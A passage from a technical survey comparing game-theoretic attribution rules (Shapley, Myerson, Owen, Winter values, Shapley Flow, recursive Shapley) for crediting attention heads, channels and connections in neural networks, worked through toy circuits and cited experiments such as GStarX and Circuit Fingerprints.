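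The table also shows why A ends up with one half. In every round, A and B gain equal amounts from their joint surplus, as do A and C, so A's score always equals the sum of B's and C's. The same holds for any central player whose neighbors have no other links, as long as every player scores 0 alone. In these cases, the central player's share again carries no information about v.

The next table adds a game in which the network scores 1 whenever B and C are both on, whether or not A is on. The graph still has the links A–B and A–C.

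| Rule | Toy circuit (A, B, C) | A idle, B and C both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Myerson | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Position | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Hamiache–Navarro | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

The position and Hamiache–Navarro values assign the same credit to a head that the network can't do without as to one that does nothing. All three graph-based rules give the idle head credit, so they violate the null player axiom as it applies to v. B and C produced the answer while the idle head, A, was off. This differs from a group of people, where crediting a go-between makes sense because the others might never have met without that person.

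The Hamiache–Navarro value has a further problem in a transformer. It equals the Shapley value on a complete graph, so adding a link between B and C to the toy circuit raises A's share from 1/2 to 2/3, even if the link carries no useful signal. Adding such a link doesn't change the Myerson or position values. Since a transformer has so many weak connections, a rule for components shouldn't depend on which of those connections the researcher counts.

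### GStarX

In *GStarX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) brought the Hamiache–Navarro value to machine learning. They used it to explain *graph neural networks*, which take a graph as input and update each node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbors. The players in their game are nodes of the input graph, such as the atoms of a molecule or the words of a parsed sentence, rather than parts of the network.

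They criticize the Shapley value for averaging over coalitions whose members are unrelated. In a positive review that contains the word "good" and the phrase "not a bad way", the coalition of "not" and "good" makes "good" look less positive, although the parse doesn't link the two words. Rules that use the graph give such a coalition no weight. The table shows the weights for an end node in a graph with three nodes in a row. The nodes are labeled as in the toy circuit, with A in the middle and B and C at the ends.

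| Rule | B joins no one | B joins A | B joins C | B joins A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Myerson | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Hamiache–Navarro | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the toy circuit, B adds to the score only when it joins a coalition containing only A, so its value is the number in the second column of weights.

Zhang and colleagues prefer the Hamiache–Navarro value to the Myerson value because they find the fairness axiom unrealistic. If a link joins a hub to a node with no other links, they argue, removing it should affect that node more than the hub. The Hamiache–Navarro value meets this requirement in the toy circuit, where removing the link A–C lowers C's value from 1/4 to 0 and leaves A's at 1/2. But the objection to the Myerson value is weaker than it seems, because although A and C both lose 1/6, that is all of C's value and only a quarter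 of A's.

The GStarX experiments selected the highest-scoring nodes of each graph and measured how much the prediction weakened without them and how well it was preserved with only them. A single score between 0 and 1 combined the two results. Averaged over six datasets, GStarX scored 0.573, while SubgraphX and GraphSVX, two methods based on the Shapley value, scored 0.557 and 0.511. GStarX came first on four datasets and SubgraphX on the other two. GStarX's largest lead was on MUTAG, a set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, where it scored 0.617 and SubgraphX scored 0.525. The MUTAG test set had only 20 molecules.

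On one of these molecules, chemists attribute the mutations to a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms. GStarX selected only the oxygens, and the network was more confident given the oxygens alone than given the whole group. SubgraphX couldn't have selected the oxygens alone, because it considers only connected sets of nodes. The example supports GStarX as a way to find what a model relies on, but part of its advantage over SubgraphX comes from its ability to select unconnected nodes rather than from how it divides credit.

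Zhang and colleagues didn't test the Myerson value, so their preference for the Hamiache–Navarro value rests on the argument about fairness. They computed the exact value only for graphs of up to ten nodes. For larger graphs, they averaged the values from random pieces with fewer than ten nodes. No piece includes the whole graph, so the average isn't guaranteed to approach the exact value, however many pieces they sample.

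In the "not" and "good" example, no messages pass between the two words when the network receives only them. They can affect each other only in the readout, the final step where the network pools all the nodes and classifies the result. Any interaction between them in v is therefore a real effect of the readout, like the one between D and E. An explanation that ignores this interaction is closer to how a person reads the sentence but less faithful to what the network computes.

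Before GStarX, a 2019 method for text called C-Shapley used a graph in a similar way, linking neighboring words. Its inventors believed it gave the Myerson value, but Zhang and colleagues found that its formula is wrong for words near the ends of a sentence. In a three-word sentence, the weights for the first word add up to 0.45 instead of 1.

More recent work also applies these values to inputs. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) estimates Myerson values for the atoms of molecules using a fast approximation of the model, an alternative to the sampling methods in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020). The Myerson–Taylor index extends the restricted game to interactions between players. No published work seems to apply the Myerson, position or Hamiache–Navarro value to neurons or attention heads.

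### Directed links

The links so far have had no direction, although a head can feed only later heads. González-Arangüena and colleagues developed a directed version of the Myerson value. They list the members of a group in every possible order and count an order as connected if a directed path leads from each member to the next. The group's dividend is then multiplied by the share of its orders that are connected. (Their model also allows scores that depend on the order in which players join, but v in an ablation study doesn't.)

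With the links A→B and A→C, the order (A, B) is connected but (B, A) is not, so the dividend of AB falls from 1 to 1/2. The dividend of AC also falls from 1 to 1/2, for the same reason. No path leads from B to C or from C to B, so none of the six orders of ABC is connected, and its dividend of −1 becomes 0. The resulting shares are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

These shares add up to 1 only by coincidence. With three backups, the new dividends add up to 3/2, which is more than the network's score. In a chain of three necessary parts, only one of the six orders follows the wiring, so the parts receive 1/18 each and 1/6 in total. The rule divides less credit in longer chains, which makes it unsuitable for networks where most behaviors pass through several layers.

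*Myerson Value of Directed Hypergraphs* (Yamada, 2021) allows a single directed link to join more than two players, which could represent two heads that jointly feed a third. Its value satisfies *strong component efficiency*. In a directed graph, a strong component is usually a set of nodes that can all reach one another along the arrows. The parts of a transformer form no loops within one pass, so each part would be a strong component by itself. If the paper uses the term in this usual sense, the axiom would give every part its add-one-in score, which is zero for all three heads in the toy circuit.

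*A Family of Position Values for Directed Communication Situations* (Gavilán, Manuel and van den Brink, 2022) extends the position value to directed graphs. A group can cooperate only if its members lie on a directed path, and the two ends of a link can take different shares of its value, with the same split for every link. If the toy circuit's two links keep their value of 1/2 each and the feeding head takes a fraction w, A gets w and B and C get (1 − w)/2 each. Neither v nor the wiring determines w, so A's share can be anything from 0 to 1.

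## Values that restrict the order in which components join

The graph-based rules alter the scores or dividends of coalitions. Another way to use the wiring is to leave v unchanged and drop some of the joining orders that the Shapley value averages over, such as those in which B or C joins before A.

For any set of permitted orders and any weighting of them, the average is still efficient and additive and gives null players zero. But it loses symmetry, because two components with the same effect on the score can have different places in the permitted orders.

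### Upstream first or upstream last

In 1992 Faigle and Kern proposed a Shapley value for players in a hierarchy. It averages only over the orders in which every player joins after its superiors, as Béal, Ferrières and Solal explain in *The Priority Value for Cooperative Games with a Priority Structure* (2020).

If A must join before the heads it feeds, the possible orders are A, B, C and A, C, B. A adds nothing when it joins because B and C are still off, and whichever head comes next gets the whole score. The shares are (0, 1/2, 1/2). If A must instead join after the heads it feeds, the possible orders are B, C, A and C, B, A. A then gets all the credit, and the shares are (1, 0, 0).

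Faigle and Kern's rule also follows from axioms, namely efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and one about *hierarchical strength*. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) defines a player's hierarchical strength in a group as the proportion of permitted orders in which that player comes last among the group's members. The axiom requires the members' shares to be proportional to their hierarchical strengths when the network scores only if the whole group is on. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) notes that if the weaker symmetry axiom replaced this one, the axioms would no longer single out one rule. When A joins first, it is never last in any group with B or C, so B gets the dividend of AB and C gets the dividend of AC. B and C split the −1 dividend of ABC, so each again ends up with 1/2.

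Upstream-first orders have some of the properties that the Shapley value lacks. B's credit never depends on a stand-in for A's output, because A is on whenever B is. Dividing A into two consecutive parts leaves B and C with 1/2 each, and adding a spare leaves A's share at 0. A suppressor also gets nonzero credit if it reads the output of the head it suppresses. In the earlier example, P would join first and get 1, and S would get −0.4 instead of 0.

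Upstream-first orders give no credit to a part whose work needs a later part. In a chain, the last part gets all the credit. If the heads of GPT-2 small join layer by layer, previous-token head 2.2 joins while every head in layers 3 to 11 is off, so it can't get any credit for supplying the induction heads. Upstream-last orders have the opposite fault, because the name movers join while all the heads in earlier layers are off.

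Béal and colleagues object that Faigle and Kern's rule ignores the scores of some coalitions. In the toy circuit with A first, the rule never uses v({B}), v({C}) or v({B, C}). Their alternative, the *priority value*, splits each coalition's dividend equally among the members over whom no other member has priority. If A has priority over B and C, A gets all three dividends and the shares are (1, 0, 0), the reverse of Faigle and Kern's result for the same hierarchy. The results differ because a player with priority has the first claim on a dividend, whereas a player who joins first joins when there may be little to gain. The objection seems weaker for networks, where a researcher may want to ignore exactly the coalitions in which a head has lost its input.

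### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, applied restricted orders to machine learning. The players are the model's input features, and the user assigns a probability to every order. In the *distal* version, known causes join before their effects, which favors root causes. The *proximate* version reverses this order and favors immediate causes.

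They argue against symmetry because it makes redundant features share the credit equally. If one feature completely determines another, both carry the same information about the prediction, but a user who knows which one is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit.

Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, which allows only one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it predicts several of the later features. They attribute roughly 3 percent of the model's accuracy to sex, which is substantial because always predicting the more common income class would already give 76 percent accuracy.

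Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change v instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

This is the model's average prediction when someone sets the features in S to their actual values and the other features respond. The "do" distinguishes setting a feature from observing it. For example, observing cold air makes winter more likely, but cooling the air doesn't change the season.

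Their main example is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Season is x₁ and temperature is x₂, and both average zero. The expected temperature in a given season is αx₁, and the model predicts βx₂.

| Rule | Credit to season | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley (missing features drawn independently of known ones) | 0 | βx₂ |
| Causal Shapley, all orders | αβx₁/2 | βx₂ − αβx₁/2 |
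| Causal Shapley, season first | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ |

Season gets a credit of αβx₁ if it joins before temperature, because it changes the expected temperature, and zero if it joins after. All of this credit is indirect. Heskes and colleagues show how to split any feature's causal value into a direct and an indirect part.

They also trained a model on real rental data and compared its predictions for a day in October and a day in December. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. Asymmetric values put great weight on season, which distinguishes a cool October day from a mild December one. Causal values credited both temperature and season.

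Asymmetric values can change abruptly when a user adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets 1/4. If the user declares that the first input precedes the second, with a causal strength of zero, the first input's asymmetric value becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1/2, while causal values over all orders stay at 1/4.

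The same thing can happen with two attention heads that, like D and E earlier, produce the answer only together. If they are in different layers, the researcher may list a link between them because the later head could read the earlier head's output. Orders that add upstream components first then give the later head all the credit instead of half, even if it doesn't use that output.

Heskes and colleagues suggest that asymmetric causal values may be preferable when the temporal order is clear, and symmetric ones when the causal model could be wrong. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both kinds and requires users to supply at least a partial causal ordering of their features. In a transformer, the order of computation is known exactly, which seems to favor asymmetric values, but they have a different meaning there.

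### Why root causes lose credit in an ablation game

Putting causes first gives season and sex more credit, but putting A first gives A none, because v treats absent players differently in the two kinds of game. In the census and rental games, the values of absent features depend on the present ones. Adding the season therefore changes the expected temperature, and the season gets credit for that change. In an ablation game, an absent component outputs its stand-in regardless of what happens upstream. When A joins first, B and C are still absent and block its signal, so the credit goes to whichever head completes the path.

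One can build a game among components that resembles the one Heskes and colleagues use. To score a coalition S, one runs the network on a corrupted prompt, pastes in the outputs that the members of S had in a healthy run, and lets all the other components recompute. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of patching. In the toy circuit, pasting in any one head's output restores the answer, so every nonempty coalition scores 1.

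| Orders averaged | Ablation game (A, B, C) | Patching game (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A before B and C | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A after B and C | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

The results in the last two rows swap between the games. A researcher who takes "causes first" from the literature on input data and applies it to ablations will therefore credit the parts nearest the output, although the rule was designed to credit root causes. To credit root causes, one can reverse the orders or switch to the patching game. Switching games seems better, since reversing the orders means testing B and C only when they have no input from A.

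The patching game doesn't solve the problem of chains. In a chain of m parts, pasting in any one part's saved output restores the answer, so averaging over all orders gives each part 1/m, and listing more parts lowers every share. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) raise a similar objection to causal Shapley values. They assign credit to connections instead of features, and their method generalizes asymmetric values and, for tree-shaped graphs, the Owen value.

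### The Owen value

In Guillermo Owen's 1977 value, the researcher sorts the players into groups, and the members of each group must join consecutively. The groups can come in any order, and so can the members within a group, so the restriction doesn't use direction.

With the groups {A} and {B, C}, the toy circuit has four permitted orders.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
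| A, then C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If the second group has k backups instead of two, A still joins after the whole group in half of the orders, so its value stays at 1/2 and each backup gets 1/(2k). The position value also gave A 1/2, but regardless of what A contributed. The Owen value depends on A's contribution, so A gets 0 if it contributes nothing and B and C are both necessary.

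A different restriction can produce the same shares, so the shares alone aren't enough to identify the restriction. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) discusses a game with the same v as the toy circuit and obtains (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) from the four orders in which the player corresponding to B does not come first.

*The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes the Owen value as two rounds of the Shapley value. In the first round, the groups are the players. {A} and {B, C} are both necessary, so each gets 1/2. The second round divides a group's share among its members using a smaller game, where a subset is worth what it would get in the first round if the rest of its group were absent. B without C would get 1/2, as would C without B, and the two together get 1/2, so the Shapley value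 gives them 1/4 each.

Owen showed that five axioms determine his value. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, list them as efficiency, additivity, the null player axiom and two forms of symmetry:

- *Symmetry within groups* gives equal shares to two interchangeable members of the same group.
- *Symmetry between groups* gives equal totals to two groups that are interchangeable when each joins as a whole.

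Interchangeable players in different groups may receive different shares. In a chain of three necessary parts with groups {A} and {B, C}, A receives 1/2, and B and C receive 1/4 each.

Under the Owen value, a group's total equals its Shapley value in the game between groups, so it doesn't depend on how many members the group has. In the simplified IOI circuit, if the four S-inhibition heads are counted separately but form a group, the name movers keep their 1/3 share instead of losing half of it, and each of the four heads gets 1/12. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses Owen values for this reason. One input to its forecasting model, past load, covers seven days. Grouping the days lets past load count equally with the other inputs before its credit is divided among the days.

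Game theorists have treated this property as a defect. If three people are all necessary, each gets 1/3, but if two of them form a group, they get only 1/2 between them instead of 2/3. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call this the Harsanyi paradox and study two alternatives that weight groups by their size. In the chain of three, such weights give {B, C} 2/3 again. Weighting by size makes sense for people deciding whether to join forces, but components don't bargain, and the weights would make the shares depend again on how finely a researcher divides the network.

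### Groups inside groups

Networks have several levels of parts, such as channels within heads and heads within layers. The *Winter value*, from 1989, extends the Owen value to a *level structure*. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (2024) defines a level structure as a sequence of nested partitions of the players. The Winter value allows only orders in which the members of every group, at every level, join consecutively.

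Suppose head B consists of two parts, B₁ and B₂, and works only if both are on. If the groups are {A} and {B₁, B₂, C}, the Owen value gives A 1/2, C 1/3 and each part of B 1/12. C's share has risen from 1/4 because C joins before at least one part of B in most orders. Making {B₁, B₂} a subgroup of the larger group restores C's 1/4 and gives each part of B 1/8.

Upstream-first orders have the same problem. With A first and B₁ before B₂, three orders remain, and C gets the credit in two of them, so its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Requiring B₁ and B₂ to join consecutively returns C's share to 1/2. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) combines the two restrictions, but to value training data.

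Blocks also reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. *ShapBPT* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1's Owen value requires eight marginal contributions, compared with 32 for its Shapley value.

### Who draws the groups

The main objection to the Owen value is that it depends on the groups, which someone has to choose. The toy circuit has five possible groupings, which give four different answers.

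| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C}, or all three together | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {A}, {B, C} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The first row has two groupings because putting everyone in one group permits the same orders as having no groups, as the slides *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* point out. In the third row, A and B form a working path and C is outside it. C joins either before both, when it can't do anything alone, or after both, when the path already works. It therefore gets zero, even though it is as capable as B.

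In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing scores from different partitions when whole groups are the players, because changing the partition changes the game. They add that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them are important individually. The same caution applies to Owen values, whose group totals come from the game between groups.

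The seriousness of the objection depends on where the groups come from. Grouping by layer is easy to specify, but in the IOI circuit it would put name mover 10.0 with negative name mover 10.7 instead of with name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Grouping by functional role fits the circuit better but leaves room for judgment. Wang, Variengien and colleagues describe seven classes, with name movers and backup name movers in separate ones. In the toy circuit, separating B from C in this way gives A a value of 2/3, whereas treating them as one role gives A 1/2. Because roles also come from earlier ablations, the value would partly repeat the findings of those experiments.

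The safest groups are those the architecture provides, such as an attention head with its channels or an MLP with its neurons. A researcher knows them before running any experiment, and with these groups, dividing one unit more finely doesn't change the shares of the others. But they don't identify backups, so component A's share can still change when a backup for it appears in another unit.

Researchers working on image explanations have tried deriving the groups from the data. *ShapBPT* divides each image into a tree of nested regions based on its content, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also computes Owen values over several levels, from large regions down to pixels. Adapting this approach to network components would require a measure of which components belong together, and the choice of measure would matter as much as the choice of groups.

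### Query, key and value inside one head

An attention head has three channels. The *query* represents what the head looks for from the current position, the *keys* represent what each token offers as a match, and the *values* carry the information the head copies. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats the three channels as players and divides the head's importance among them, using all six orders in which they can join.

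1. Run two competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model separately and subtract their last-layer vectors. The difference is the direction that separates the answers.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and save each head's queries, keys and values.
3. For each of the eight subsets of channels, run the head with those channels from the clean prompt and the others from the corrupted prompt. Its score is how strongly the output aligns with the answer direction.
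4. Compute each channel's Shapley value from the eight scores.

The query joins first in two of the six orders, second after the key in one, second after the value in one, and last in two. Its share is therefore

φ_Q = (S_Q − S_∅)/3 + (S_QK − S_K)/6 + (S_QV − S_V)/6 + (S_QKV − S_KV)/3,

where each subscript lists the clean channels. The three shares add up to S_QKV − S_∅.

Saurez and colleagues use these shares to trace importance backward through the network. For each channel of a head, they calculate what fraction of the relevant signal came from each earlier component. They then weight these fractions by the channels' shares and multiply by the head's importance to get each earlier component's credit. As printed, their algorithm multiplies by the later component's importance twice, which appears to be a mistake.

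On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the query dominated in name movers and the key dominated in S-inhibition heads. The name-mover result fits the known circuit, because S-inhibition heads act at the final position, where the name movers compute their queries. Saurez and colleagues sort heads by the sign of their total contribution. They interpret negative heads as suppressing wrong answers, but this can't be right for the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. The shares cover only the final position, while previous-token and duplicate-token heads act earlier in the sentence.

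To test the whole method, they built circuits from its scores and compared them with circuits from two other methods. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and EAP-IG is a refined version of it. For IOI, the table shows the gap between the circuits' performance and the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

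| Model | Circuit Fingerprints | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The tasks also included subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. EAP-IG had the smaller gap in all 11 combinations of model and task, while plain EAP did better in seven, tied in three and did worse in one. Saurez and colleagues aimed only to show that a method without gradients could find similar circuits, not to beat these methods, and the gaps are mostly small.

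The comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the Shapley step, because it did not include a version of the method with equal weights for the three channels. Each head also has its own separate game, scored by that head's output, so later components cannot affect the score. An Owen or Winter value would instead measure a channel's contribution with other heads on and off. If a head needs all three channels clean to produce any useful output, each channel gets an equal share of 1/3, as the parts of a chain do.

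## Values for connections and paths

The rules so far divide one total among all the parts, so two parts that pass on the same signal have to share the credit for it. Another approach is to credit the connections between parts. When a signal travels through several parts in a row, each connection can then get full credit, just as a liter of water flowing through three pipes in a row counts as a liter in each. Only the shares of parallel connections have to add up to the total.

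A connection needs an "off" state to be a player. Suppose the network runs on two prompts, a foreground prompt that produces the behavior and a background prompt that doesn't. A connection delivers the sender's current output when it is on and the sender's output from the background prompt when it is off. Turning off one connection doesn't stop the sender from reaching other parts through its other connections. The total to divide is the difference between the scores on the two prompts. Substituting the background output amounts to resample ablation with a deliberately chosen prompt. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues used on the IOI circuit, manipulates connections in a similar way but doesn't divide a total among them.

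### Shapley Flow

Shapley Flow, a method by Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, assigns credit to the connections in a causal graph. They designed it for a model's inputs, and their first example is a model that predicts whether pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, which make the pavement wet, but the model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness as inputs. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit because the model doesn't use it directly, while asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit because it determines the other variables.

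Wang, Wiens and Lundberg trace the disagreement to where each method draws the line between data and model. An *explanation boundary* is a cut through the graph with all the sources on one side and the output on the other. Everything on the output side counts as the model, and the connections that cross the cut are its inputs. Marginal values use the cut just before the original model, and asymmetric values use the cut just after the season. Shapley Flow gives each connection one share that holds for every cut, and it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

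- *Efficiency*: on every cut, the shares of the connections that cross it add up to the difference between the foreground and background outputs.
- *Linearity*: the shares for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the shares for each model.
- *Dummy*: a connection gets 0 if adding it never changes the output.
- *Boundary consistency*: a connection that crosses two different cuts gets the same share on both.

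Without boundary consistency, showing more of a model's internals in the graph could change the credit upstream, even though the model is the same. Boundary consistency and efficiency together imply *flow conservation*, meaning that the shares on the connections into a part have the same total as the shares on the connections out of it.

Boundary consistency also limits the order in which messages can travel. Suppose one branch of the graph splits into connections b and c, while connection a belongs to another branch. If every order counted, a's message could arrive between those of b and c. A cut further upstream treats the whole branch with b and c as a single step, so nothing can arrive in the middle of it. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg construct a score that depends on exactly this timing, and a then gets positive credit on one cut and none on the other. They therefore count only the orders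 that are possible on every cut. These are the orders of a *depth-first search*, which follows each message all the way to the output before it starts the next:

1. Set every part to its background output.
2. Choose an order for the outgoing connections of each part.
3. Send the input's foreground value along its first connection. The receiver recomputes its output from whatever its incoming connections have delivered so far.
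4. Follow the receiver's own outgoing connections in the same way, down to the output, before returning to the sender's next connection.
5. Whenever a message reaches the output, credit the change in the output to every connection on the path the message took.
6. Continue until messages have traveled along every path, then average the credits over all the orders.

As a formula, the share of a path p is

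φ(p) = (1/|Π|) Σ [ v(paths up to and including p) − v(paths before p) ], summed over all orders in Π,

where Π is the set of path orders that a depth-first search can produce, and v is the output after messages have traveled along the listed paths in that order. The share of a connection is the sum of φ(p) over all the paths that contain it. This is the Shapley value's average over orders, with paths in place of parts and fewer permitted orders.

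### The toy circuit as a flow

To apply this to the toy circuit, we add an input that feeds A and an output that B and C feed. A has two outgoing connections, so there are two orders. If B comes first, the message through A and B raises the output from 0 to 1, and each of the three connections on that path gets a credit of 1. The message through C then changes nothing. If C comes first, the path through C gets the credit instead. On average, the connection from the input to A gets 1 and each of the other four gets 1/2.

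Wang, Wiens and Lundberg define a part's importance as the sum of its outgoing shares, which gives A an importance of 1 and B and C 1/2 each. With k backups, A still has an importance of 1 and each backup has 1/k, so adding a backup lowers the importance only of the parts it can replace.

A chain has only one path, so every link gets a value of 1, however many parts the researcher lists. In one check, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg built a chain of four identical variables and a model that uses only the last. Marginal Shapley values gave all the credit to the last variable, asymmetric Shapley values gave it all to the first, and Shapley Flow assigned the full effect to every link.

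Dividing a path into more successive connections therefore doesn't change the values, but splitting a connection into parallel ones still does. Suppose a researcher counts A's connection to B as two connections, one to B's query and one to its keys, and B needs both. A now has three outgoing connections. The one to C gets 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the two to B get 1/6 each. If A instead connects to a relay, and both connections to B start at that relay, the relay receives 1/2 and passes 1/4 through each connection.

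The ablation game had the same scores whether C works all the time or starts only when B stops. Flows can distinguish these cases, because in the second case C needs an extra connection through which B suppresses it.

| Connection | C always works | C works only when B is silent |
|---|---|---|
| input → A | 1 | 1 |
| A → B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A → C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B → C | none | −1/4 |
| B → output | 1/2 | 3/4 |
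| C → output | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The negative share comes from one of the four possible orders. In that order, A's message reaches C first, and C turns the output on. B's message to C then turns C off, so the output drops to 0 until B's message to the output restores it. In the other three orders, B's message to C never changes the output.

C's connection to the output receives a share of 1/4 even though C is inactive on both the foreground and the background prompt. The share reflects how C would behave at intermediate stages, so it doesn't measure a signal that passed through the intact network.

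Flows can also expose a suppressor. If S, the suppressor in the earlier example, reads P's output, P's connection to the output gets 1 and S's gets −0.4, the same credit the two heads received under upstream-first orders. But if P and S work separately and only a later readout combines them, the graph has no connection from P to S, and S gets 0, as it did under the Shapley value.

A connection that does nothing doesn't change how credit is divided. If heads D and E produce the answer only together, each gets 1/2, even if the graph includes a useless connection from D to E. In the ablation game, upstream-first orders gave E all the credit in this case.

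### A test on linear models

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested Shapley Flow on linear models, where the right answers are known. They used health records of 9,932 people and random synthetic graphs with ten nodes. A feature's direct effect is its weight times its change in value. They define its indirect effect as the change in the output when someone changes the feature and everything downstream responds. The table gives the average absolute error over 1,000 test examples. On-manifold Shapley values, one of the methods compared, fill in missing features with values that typically accompany the known ones.

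| Method | Direct, health | Direct, synthetic | Indirect, health | Indirect, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| On-manifold Shapley | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The other methods produce one number per feature, so they can't match two different targets. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg present the test as a sanity check, and it is an easy one. In a linear model, features don't interact and every order gives the same credits, so a single order gives the exact answer. The test therefore can't show how well the rule handles backups or suppressors.

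The nonlinear examples in Shapley Flow have no known correct answers, but one of them shows that a single number can hide opposing effects. For one person in a census dataset, every other method tested made age look unimportant to the predicted income. Shapley Flow showed that age raised the prediction through some connections and lowered it through others.

### The recursive Shapley value

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) introduced a second rule for connections, the recursive Shapley value, in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*. Singal and Michailidis (2024) extended it to graphs with random noise and compared it with older measures of causal effects in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*.

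The older measures work well in linear graphs but can fail in nonlinear ones. If X₂ = 2X₁, X₃ = 3X₁ and Y = 5X₁ + X₂ + X₃, raising X₁ from 0 to 1 raises Y by 10. Of this, 5 arrives directly, 2 through X₂ and 3 through X₃. If instead X₂ = X₁ and Y = X₁·X₂, raising X₁ from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 1. The *natural direct effect* is the change in Y when X₁ changes but X₂ keeps its old value, here 1·0 − 0 = 0. The *natural indirect effect* is the change in Y when X₂ responds but Y still receives the old X₁, here 0·1 − 0 = 0. Both effects are 0, so neither route gets any credit for the total effect of 1.

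Each of these effects is an add-one-in score for a connection. Y works like an AND gate, so restoring one connection alone changes nothing.

The recursive Shapley value starts at the input and works down:

1. Add a starting point with a connection to every source. These connections are the players of the first game, and the score is the network's output with all later connections on. Their Shapley values are the flows into the sources.
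2. At each part that has received a flow, play a new game whose players are the part's outgoing connections. A set of them is worth the flow that would have reached the part if only those outgoing connections had been on.
3. Compute that hypothetical flow by replaying the games upstream with the other outgoing connections off. This makes the rule recursive.
4. Give each outgoing connection its Shapley value in this game, and continue to the output.

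With Y = X₁·X₂, turning off either of X₁'s outgoing connections reduces X₁'s flow from 1 to 0, so each connection gets 1/2. In the toy circuit, A's flow is 1 as long as at least one of its outgoing connections is on, so each also gets 1/2. The recursive value agrees with Shapley Flow in both cases and in the standby circuit.

Four axioms determine the rule uniquely. One is flow conservation, which also requires the flows from the starting point to add up to the total effect. The others apply the symmetry, null player and additivity axioms to the game at each part. Under symmetry, two outgoing connections get equal flows if they always make the same difference to the flow their sender receives.

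Singal and Michailidis also apply the rule to *overdetermination*, where several causes are each sufficient for an effect. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock would shatter it, but Suzy's hits first. A simple graph contains only the two throws and the bottle. A more detailed one adds the hits, with a connection from Suzy's hit to Billy's because his rock can't hit a bottle that is already broken. This detailed graph has the same connections as the standby circuit, with Suzy as B and Billy as C.

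| Measure | Simple graph (Suzy, Billy) | Detailed graph (Suzy, Billy) |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific effect (one path on at a time) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| Recursive Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

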